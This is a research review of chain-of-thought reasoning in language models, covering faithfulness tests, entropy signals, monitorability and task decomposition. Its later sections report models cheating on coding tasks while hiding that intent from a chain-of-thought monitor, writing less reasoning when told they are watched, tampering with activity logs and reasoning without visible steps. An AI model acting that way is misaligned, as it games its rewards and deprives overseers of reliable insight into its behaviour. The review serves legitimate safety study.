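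Measuring the share of error that comes from variance has drawn criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but that is little evidence of whether it would reliably pursue a harmful goal. In an online discussion, Sohl-Dickstein, the "Hot Mess" paper's senior author, said that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error rate but do not try to control how it splits between bias and variance.

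The amount of variance in a model's answers is a better measure of their predictability than variance's share of the error. If easier steps halve the variance and cut the squared bias by three quarters, the model's answers become more consistent, but its error-incoherence rises because variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

None of these experiments compares chains of thought with direct answers either. In the artificial worlds of Prystawski and colleagues, written steps removed a consistent error but added variation between runs. It is therefore uncertain whether steps make the answer itself more predictable. The evidence that they do is strongest for answers combined from several runs.

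### Agreement and a steady fall in uncertainty

If a model's runs usually agree when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, an observer can use agreement to predict success. Self-consistency, a common method, samples several complete chains and takes the most frequent final answer. Xinghao Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested self-consistency with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems. A single chain was right 63.0% of the time, and a vote among three chains was right 66.0%. Accuracy was 70.6% on the 73.7% of problems where the three chains agreed most.

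Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. It is a measure of variance, and such a mistake is pure bias.

In the main experiment, Zhao looked for a signal inside a single chain. After each step, the model completed the solution from that point five times, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five final answers. The entropy is 0 if all five answers match, 0.72 bits if four match, and 1.37 bits if three match and the other two differ from each other.

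In a chain with the values 1.37, 0.72 and 0, uncertainty about the answer falls at every step. In one with the values 1.37, 0, 0.72 and 0, it falls by the same amount overall but rises once along the way. Chains whose uncertainty never rose by more than a tiny tolerance were right more often.

| Test | Steady fall: share right | At least one rise: share right |
|---|---|---|
| 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 46.8% |
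| 300 GSM8K problems, Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 37.6% |
| All 1,319 GSM8K test problems | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| 500 harder mathematics problems | 63.7% | 30.4% |

Chains with more rises in entropy were less accurate. On the full GSM8K test, accuracy was 93.2% for chains with no rises, 86.4% for those with one and 72.3% for those with two. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict whether a chain's answer was correct, partly because entropy fell quickly in some chains that settled on a wrong answer.

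The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Zhao repeated the small GSM8K test with three different random seeds, the difference was between 5.2 and 13.8 percentage points, not 22. Overall accuracy was also about 90% on the full test but 63% on the sample of 300. That gap is too large to be chance, so the conditions of the two runs must have differed.

Even when uncertainty fell steadily, 31% of chains in the first test were wrong. On the same share of problems, agreement among three chains was slightly more accurate, at 70.6% compared with 68.8%. Three-chain agreement also used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem compared with about 1,500. However, following a single chain shows where the uncertainty rose.

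### Uncertainty within a step and across the whole chain

Other researchers use the entropy of the next token, averaged over each step, instead of the entropy of the final answer. This needs no extra runs, but it can be high just because the model could word a step in many ways, even if nearly all of them lead to the same answer.

A drop in entropy from one step to the next is almost no help in judging whether a step is correct. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, tested this by having five models read solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The scores for separating correct steps from these first mistakes were between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

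Correct and incorrect solutions were easier to tell apart when taken whole, because entropy generally fell further and ended lower in the correct ones. But correct solutions are more common on easier problems, where a model may be more certain anyway, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that the models detected the mistakes.

According to one theory of human language, speakers spread information evenly over a sentence so that no part of it overloads the listener. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) asked whether good chains of thought also spread information evenly across their steps. They measured the information in each step by its average next-token entropy.

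One study distinguished two ways a reasoning chain can be even. A chain is smooth if entropy rarely jumps between neighbouring steps, and it is even overall if entropy varies little across the whole chain. A chain whose entropy falls gradually from high to low is smooth but uneven overall. In the study's tests, correct chains tended to have this shape, while incorrect ones tended to be more even overall but with sudden spikes.

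To test whether the shape could help pick out good answers, they drew five chains for each question and compared different rules for selecting one. The next table shows the accuracy of three small reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Chain selected | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Lowest entropy | 48% | 34% | 60% |
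| Smoothest | 53% | 39% | 69% |
| Least smooth | 27% | 36% | 63% |
| Most uneven overall | 52% | 37% | 70% |
| Most even overall | 33% | 27% | 66% |

The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference between 48% and 53% is one or two questions. On some of the other tests, existing measures of confidence did as well or better. Chain length may also explain part of the benefit. The researchers counted sudden jumps without adjusting for the number of steps, so a short chain has fewer places where a jump can occur. Shorter chains for the same question are also often more accurate.

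Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, also found that whether entropy falls or rises over a chain of reasoning matters more than whether it stays low throughout. Chains in which entropy tended to fall were much shorter than those in which it tended to rise. High entropy often appeared where a model was reconsidering its work, so penalising it everywhere could discourage useful checks.

They used this in training, by adding a reward for falling entropy to chains that reached the right answer. Rewarding only the total fall would ignore everything between the first step and the last, so they defined a running trend

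Sₜ = 0.9 Sₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ),

where Hₜ is the entropy at step t and S₁ is zero. The reward is the sum of the trends. A chain with entropies of 3, 2, 1 and 0 earns 5.61, while one with 3, 2, 3 and 0 earns 3.81, although both fall by 3 overall.

Training with this reward shortened the reasoning chains of a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters by 67% and raised its accuracy by 9.9% across four tests. The training also rewarded correct answers, so lower entropy may not account for the whole gain in accuracy.

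### Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

So an observer can predict success from a chain of reasoning somewhat better than chance, mainly by following the chain as a whole. A simpler way would be to use the model's own confidence, which is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Zhao calculated a confidence value for each step from the probabilities of its tokens and compared it with how often the final answer was right. The average gap between the two grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, so confidence was a worse guide to correctness later in the chain.

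This result is weaker than it looks. At the first step, the formula gave every problem a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, which is about 0.18 too high for a model that is right 63% of the time. Only longer chains have an eighth step. If those chains were right half the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow to 0.31 even if confidence stayed the same. Zhao also notes that eight steps are too few for a statistical test to confirm the trend.

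Good calibration isn't enough to predict individual failures. A model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Their confidence also separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, but on GAIA this did not improve noticeably, and in some of the most recent models it got worse.

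## Whether the written steps determine the answer

An observer who judges an answer by its chain of thought assumes that the model used that chain to reach the answer. This is the fifth premise, and it can be false even when every step is correct.

### Faithful and load-bearing steps

A written step is load-bearing if changing it changes the answer. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, which requires the written steps to reflect the computation that produced the answer. An experimenter can find load-bearing steps by editing the text, but testing faithfulness requires some knowledge of what caused the answer.

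Suppose a user asks for 47 × 36 and says they got 1,792. The model writes 47 × 30 = 1,510 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds them to get 1,792. If someone corrected 1,510 to 1,410 before the addition, the model would answer 1,692, so the answer depends on that step. But if the model wrote 1,510 only because the user's figure made that number more probable, the written steps aren't faithful, since they leave out the real reason for the answer.

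A model can also use a step even if editing that step doesn't change the answer. Suppose the model normally uses the 1,410 it has written, and an experimenter changes it to 1,510. The question is still in the context, so the model may work out 47 × 30 again and still answer 1,692. According to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that models solve problems through shortcuts while also following the step-by-step procedure, and that the two pathways join in the later layers.

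### Cutting the chain, spoiling it and adding a hint

Researchers can test whether a model needs all its written steps by cutting its chain of thought short and making it answer at once. If the answer is the same as the one it gives after the full chain, the model did not need the remaining steps. Lanham and colleagues used this test in 2023, and also planted mistakes in chains to see whether the answers changed. How much the models relied on their chains varied widely from task to task. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied on them less.

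The effect of cutting a chain short depends on where it is cut. A model that has written 1,410 and 282 may give 1,692 without writing the addition, but that doesn't show that the two products were unnecessary. Cuts near the end mostly test whether the model needs to recheck its work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a 2025 analysis in which reasoning models rarely changed an answer when they rechecked it. Training on chains that included these rechecks still made the models' first attempts more accurate.

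Hint tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, because the experimenter supplies one cause of the answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer choices in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote chains of thought justifying it without mentioning the pattern.

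Reasoning models write much more than ordinary models, so they have more room to mention a hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The share of chains that mentioned the hint was often below 20%. Other studies from that year found that reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones but still far from reliable, and that chains were sometimes unfaithful even when nothing had been planted in the prompt.

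These tests mostly use hints that a model can follow without any computation. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot reports that models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint required computation, they wrote that computation in the chain. Emmons and colleagues had described this effect earlier, and Dhoot reproduced it in eleven models. In the multiplication example, the hint "the answer is 1,692" needs no steps. The hint "the answer is the number of minutes in 28 hours and 12 minutes" needs a multiplication and an addition, which a model may be unable to do without writing them out. A low rate of mentioning easy hints is therefore weak evidence about chains in which the model does most of the computation needed to solve a problem.

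### What models do after a false step

Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They planted a mistake in one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If they had instead shown the model the whole chain, including the mistake, and asked for an answer in a new turn, the model could have solved the question from scratch.

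In one example, a chain states that a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, making 8. In the edited step, she buys 7 more, making 12. The model can then ignore the false step and continue with 8 apples, point out that the problem gives 3 and correct the total, or carry the error through to a wrong answer.

The main experiment collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

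| Questions | Right answers before editing | Ignored the false step | Corrected it | Carried it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

A false step changed the model's answer more often on sets of questions where the model was less accurate. On GSM8K, the model reached the correct answer in nearly all the chains despite the false step, usually without commenting on it. Similarly, the R1 models mentioned earlier often reached the correct answer while a planted mistake stayed in the text.

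Jia and Mu had another language model judge whether each continuation that reached the right answer had ignored the false step or corrected it. These judgments are unreliable, because the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the model's instructions. The last column doesn't depend on those instructions, because it counts wrong final answers. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether the continuation had carried the error through.

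Those readers did find that the automatic scoring had marked some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong when the answer was a word or an option letter. In a random sample, they found that the model had carried the error through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K. The order is the same as in the table, but the sample contained only 60 continuations across all three sets, too few to show how large the differences are.

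Jia and Mu consider the differences among MMLU subjects their best evidence because every question has the same four-option format and they made the same kinds of edits in every subject.

| MMLU subject | Right answers before editing | Carried the false step through |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 7.5% |
| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% |
| High-school physics | 67% | 35.2% |
| College mathematics | 36% | 52.2% |

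Even here, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model followed the false step. A model that scores 36% on four-option questions may be guessing on most of them. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, more than half of its right answers are luck, and almost any change to the text could make them wrong. Jia and Mu measured the share of tokens introduced by the edit that reappeared in the continuation. On MMLU, it was 3.8% when the model carried the error through and 1.9% when it ignored the error. The difference is in the expected direction, but some answers may still have changed only because almost any edit would have changed them.

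The model carried errors through more often when the false step came early in the chain. It did so in 33.5% of cases when the edit came a quarter of the way in and in 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way in, partly because an early mistake has more steps left to affect. The share was 19.7% with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more.

### Whether the kind of false step matters

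On GSM8K, the original edits changed a number or an operation, for example turning a plus into a minus. On the other two sets, the edits were false statements in words, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or reversing a conclusion. The differences between the sets could have come from the kind of edit rather than the difficulty of the questions. To separate these explanations, Jia and Mu made edits in words on GSM8K and numerical edits on some harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

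| Kind of false step | Carried through on GSM8K | Carried through on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |
| A changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |

They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit. In a statistical model of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%.

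Their own figures don't support such a one-sided conclusion for individual tasks. On the same arithmetic problems, the share is 45.9 percentage points higher when the edit changes a number than when it makes a false claim in words. With edits in words, moving from easy problems to hard ones raises the share by only 12.1 points.

Numerical edits can also have less effect than edits in words. In abstract algebra, college mathematics and formal logic, the model carried through 40.7% to 52.2% of false claims in words. When Jia and Mu made numerical edits in those three subjects and in high-school mathematics, the model carried through at most 18.6% of them in any subject. Numerical edits also did slightly less damage than edits in words when the task was evaluating true-or-false expressions or counting objects.

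The 98.8% figure depends heavily on which continuations are in the pool. Only 939 of the 28,584 are numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, so even a large effect there has little weight. Using a single average for each kind of edit also partly cancels effects in opposite directions. The analysis also puts multistep arithmetic on its own difficulty level, which contains only numerical edits, so some of the edit's effect is counted as difficulty. This makes little difference on its own, since the share for difficulty was still 97.1% when Jia and Mu put all the BIG-Bench Hard tasks on one level.

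The results suggest that a false step changes the answer when later steps use the altered content and the model has no easier way to reach the answer. In multistep arithmetic, later steps calculate with earlier numbers, so a wrong number can make the answer wrong. In a logic problem, a changed number may be irrelevant. The size of the error made little difference in multistep arithmetic, where the model carried through 68.1% of the errors when the edit added 1 to a number and 66.4% when it doubled the number.

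### Small models and finished reasoning

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets. It carried 12.4% of false steps through to its answer on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. The weaker model therefore depended more on its written steps for the same questions, as one would expect if this dependence increases with how hard a question is for the particular model.

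The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, does not fit this pattern. It answered only 20.2% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly before editing, yet carried through only 16.8% of the false steps. It carried through 2.7% on MMLU and 5.1% on GSM8K, although its accuracy was higher on MMLU. Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning gives a model a habit of checking its work.

The design of the test could also explain this result. The model first writes a long section of thinking and then a numbered solution, and Jia and Mu edited only the solution. By then the model had probably reached its answer in the thinking section and could copy it from there. Editing the solution therefore does little to show whether the answer depended on the thinking.

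None of the three models has more than nine billion parameters. The experiments ran on a single graphics processor, which was not enough to repeat them on models with 70 billion parameters or more. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. The general relationship may still hold for them on much harder questions, because problems that are difficult for Gemma may be trivial for a larger model.

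### Easy steps in a problem that is still hard

These results create a tension between the first and fifth premises. People split a problem to make it easier for the model, but if the whole problem is easy, the written steps constrain the model's answer less. Both premises can hold only when each step is easy but the whole problem is still too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps.

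Multistep arithmetic comes close to this combination for Gemma, because each operation is simple but the result depends on all of them. A wrong number usually led to a wrong answer. The school problems in GSM8K also have easy steps, but Gemma could nearly always recover from a false one. The theories of serial work and joint dependence predict this kind of difference. A model can ignore its own text even more freely on reducible problems, where skipping a step makes the next one no harder.

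The set of problems that meet both conditions changes as models improve. One model may need a chain of thought that a stronger model writes without needing it, and readers can't tell from the text which is the case.

Whether the written steps determine the answer matters to anyone who uses them to supervise a model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, it is now typical for one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning so that it can intervene before the other does harm. Jia and Mu point out that on easy tasks, an error in the text may be a false alarm, and error-free text may hide a shortcut. On hard tasks the text matters more, but the monitor has to act before the model follows a false step to the end.

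A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being perfectly faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought detected misbehaviour better than those that saw only the model's actions. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor. This fits the idea that long work is harder to do without writing it down, though a chain's length doesn't establish that the model used every step.

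### Harder problems without visible reasoning

AISI measured how much models can do without writing any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve this way would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

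Part of the improvement seems to come from better prediction of text in general. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, using a measure called perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. If this correlation holds, ordinary progress in training will keep extending what models can do without written reasoning, even if no developer aims for that.

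Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. In a looped transformer, the text passes through some of the same layers several times before the model produces a token, which increases the number of successive operations behind each token. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra uses this design. Raschka, discussing those reports, notes that looping does not in itself suppress the visible chain of thought. A model that does more computation per token may need fewer written steps, and a larger model may need fewer for the same reason.

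A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still use the steps when it does write them. GPT-6 Astra may rely on its written results when it is free to write during a 40-minute problem, just as people who can multiply in their heads may still rely on paper. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat the ability to reason without a written chain as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model will be to monitor.

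Their other indicator is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI tested it by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, as 凤凰网 reports, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

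OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that they were being monitored. The amount of written reasoning can therefore depend on what a model has been told about monitoring, as well as on how much work the problem takes.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their written reasoning still showed it, and the research organisation METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

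### Looking inside the network

Researchers can edit the chain of thought to test how it affects the answer. To test how the model's computation affects the chain, they have to look at its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, probes on certain layers can predict whether a model's answer is correct, and this information is closely related to whether the model goes back over its work.

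Jia and Mu used probes more narrowly, to try to predict from Gemma's activations around the false step whether the model would ignore it. Their best probe was right 79.4% of the time, compared with about 67% for always guessing the most common outcome. Its targets were the labels from the other language model, so part of its score may come from reproducing that model's mistakes. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing that the model had ignored the error.

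A probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Jia and Mu pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with carrying an error through. Across 11,556 generated texts, this did not reliably change what the model did. When they combined eight directions and pushed hard, the outcome changed in 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had carried an error through.

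Anthropic's circuit tracing follows individual computations through a network, which lets researchers distinguish a faithful explanation from one that the model constructed to fit its answer. It gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it takes so much work that researchers have applied it only to individual examples. They cannot yet use it to estimate how often a model's chains of thought are faithful.

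### Penalising what a model writes

If a chain of thought reveals bad behaviour, a developer might try to train the behaviour away by penalising the text. If the penalty depends only on the text, the model can avoid it equally well by stopping the behaviour or by no longer mentioning it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and lowered its reward when a second model found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under too much of this training pressure, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intent to cheat. Judging the training by the chains of thought alone would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimisation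 pressure directly on chains of thought.

Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for writing chains that keep as much information as possible about their output. In models whose chains had become less informative, in some cases because training had compressed the text or pressured the model to satisfy a monitor, the method restored much of what a monitor could learn from the chains. It also made the behaviour of models that had not been degraded in this way easier to predict on three sets of safety tests.

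Written steps can contain information about an answer without having produced it, so these gains could occur even if the model never used the steps.

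## Answering and checking sub-questions separately

A model can write steps that it doesn't use, partly because it has the whole question in its context while it writes them. The alternative is to answer each sub-question in a separate call that contains only that sub-question, not the original question. A person or another model can then check each answer without reading the rest. MAKER used separate calls for the moves of a puzzle, where the researchers already had a good way to split the task. Some AI safety researchers have the more ambitious aim of answering questions, or judging answers, that are too hard for any one person or model involved.

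### Hard questions from small pieces

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, asks whether "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture can solve difficult problems. In 15 minutes, a person with a computer can look up facts and do calculations, but can't learn enough physics to explain how supersymmetry breaks. Ought hopes that many people working within this limit, each on one piece of a problem, could together answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

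In a primer with the same title, Ought contrasts two ways to build AI systems. One is to split a task into steps that people can understand and supervise each step. The other is to supervise only the final result. R1-Zero's training was close to the second.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the method's central operation, Amp(M), as a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, M learns to imitate Amp(M), the human uses the improved M to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

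Barnes, a researcher who worked on these methods, described the cycle in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task and passes the pieces to the model, and a new model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. This new model does the work of a two-level tree, and each further round adds a level. If every task splits into three, a six-level tree has 243 small tasks at the bottom.

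Christiano and colleagues found that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviour on algorithmic problems without an outside reward. People usually know how to split such problems into parts, but they may not know how to split the questions they most want help with.

### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research group, tested factored cognition with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The model had to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. It either gave the answer directly or rewrote the expression one operation at a time, replacing 1 − 3 with −2, then −2 × 7 with −14, and so on until it reached −30. Every prompt included ten worked examples. An expression's depth is the number of operations that must be done in sequence.

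| Depth | Right with steps | Right with a direct answer | Stepwise solutions with a broken format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 46.3% |

Steps helped at every depth. Blank spaces in place of the steps did not help, which agrees with the result Wei and colleagues got with dots.

EleutherAI also reports that mistakes rose from 34% to 80% between depths 1 and 3, and suggests that the steps had become too complex for the model. EleutherAI calls this figure the share of steps that were wrong, but at each depth it is close to the share of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers would rise with longer solutions even if the steps stayed equally hard.

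The accuracies are better evidence that the steps got harder. If each extra level had the same success rate as the first, the model would have been right 29% of the time at depth 3, not 17%. A likely reason is that the model copies out the rest of the expression at each step, and deeper expressions give it more to copy. Most of the broken solutions had formatting errors such as unbalanced brackets.

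GPT-3 wrote all those steps in one context. A second experiment used separate calls to evaluate functions defined in terms of one another, where each value of h needs two values of g and each value of g needs two of f. One call listed the values needed, others calculated them, and another combined the results. Accuracy was 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at the three depths, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% for direct answers. Accuracy with separate calls fell faster than in the first experiment, as expected when the number of values roughly doubles at each level.

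The combining prompt may have made things worse. EleutherAI's published example gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44. If the experiment used the same text, the prompt taught the model to ignore the results it received.

Steps made almost no difference on MathQA, a set of math word problems with five answer options each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI points out that the worked solutions were messy and often left out the difficult part, such as the need to use the relation between distance, speed and time. The model could imitate the form of such a solution and still have to make the hardest inference without writing out any steps for it.

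### Do separate contexts make reasoning more faithful?

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They ran one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Questions in two of the sets, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, each require several facts to answer. The other two sets cover elementary science and common misconceptions.

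One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model could write an ordinary chain of thought, or write sub-questions and answers in a single context, noting that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004. It could also use separate contexts, listing the sub-questions in one call and answering each in a new call. If a sub-question depended on an earlier answer, the model inserted that answer into the sub-question before sending it to the new call. In a final call, the model received the original question with all the sub-answers and chose an option.

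The researchers then cut the reasoning short, inserted an error into one step and had the model redo the later steps, or added something to the prompt that could bias the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
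| Answers changed by a planted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biasing prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts gave the best results on all three tests of faithfulness but the worst accuracy. Most of the extra sensitivity to planted errors was already there when the model wrote sub-questions and answers in one context, and separating the contexts added only 4.9 percentage points. A wrong date in a one-line answer may be harder to work around than a wrong sentence in a longer argument.

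Separating the contexts mattered much more for bias. Nearly all of the bias came from prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. These prompts lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with a chain of thought, 29.1 points with sub-questions answered in one context and 9.2 points with sub-questions answered in separate contexts. The drop was 16.6 points when the model saw worked examples and answered directly, so writing steps in a single context made it more suggestible.

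When the model answers all the sub-questions in one context, the user's suggestion is present for every answer, even in a question-and-answer format. With separate contexts, the suggestion appears only in the calls that choose the sub-questions and the final answer, which may be why some of its effect remained. The other bias, worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), changed accuracy by less than three points with each of the three methods.

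These results are compatible with Jia and Mu's finding that a false step matters less when the question is easy. The model could answer most of the questions without any steps, getting 79.7% right with worked examples but no reasoning. Even with separate contexts, planting an error left about two thirds of the answers unchanged. The final call contains the original question, so the model can still answer from that and ignore the sub-answers. Separate contexts give a model fewer ways to bypass its written steps, but they can't make it rely on steps it doesn't need.

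When a model's answer depends more on its steps, its mistakes in those steps also lower its accuracy more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, or repeated a question that had already gone unanswered. On elementary science questions, answering sub-questions in separate contexts gave 85.7% accuracy, compared with 88.0% when the model saw worked examples and then answered directly.

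The study covers one model from 2023, and later evidence on accuracy is mixed. In tests by Madhwal and colleagues, supplying sub-questions often helped smaller models but did not reliably help the strongest ones.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) refines such tests by corrupting steps at different positions to find where in the chain a step most influences the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged over all positions, which hides differences between them.

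Even when a step influences the answer, a monitor may not be able to use it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two experiments. One found causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but a monitor with full information about the task failed. In the other, the monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful.

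### Work that splits in parallel and work that doesn't

Developers also split a task among a team of agents, each with its own context. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared such teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work, in others the members discussed it, and some teams did both. In the simplest teams, the members worked alone and a program joined their results without comparing them.

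| Task set | Success of a single agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did much better in finance because the work splits naturally. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings.

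The Minecraft tasks were mostly sequences in which each action depended on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can see the inventory. The messages between agents used computation that a single agent could spend on the plan.

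Kim and colleagues also propose that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold alone could explain the contrast between finance and Minecraft. But single agents did about as badly on web browsing and terminal commands as on finance, and teams improved little or not at all on those two tasks, so the structure of the work seems to matter too.

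The threshold is uncertain. It matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and terminal commands, but the threshold term in the researchers' formula was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for having only six task sets.

Independent teams, whose members never communicated, did worst overall, succeeding on 37.0% of tasks compared with 46.6% for single agents. By these rates, they failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. The paper also reports that they amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures.

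### When the pieces are easy but joining them is hard

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured where splitting a problem goes wrong. In their method, a model either classifies a problem as simple enough to solve or splits it into pieces, which it handles the same way. The prompt for each piece leaves out the larger problem it came from. If one piece needs another's result, the model uses a label such as P-1 in place of that result, and the program fills in the answer later. The model then merges the answers, level by level.

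They prove that splitting a problem can beat answering it directly only if the model is more likely to split and merge correctly than to solve the whole problem directly, and only if each piece is easier for it than the whole. They assume that merging never repairs an error.

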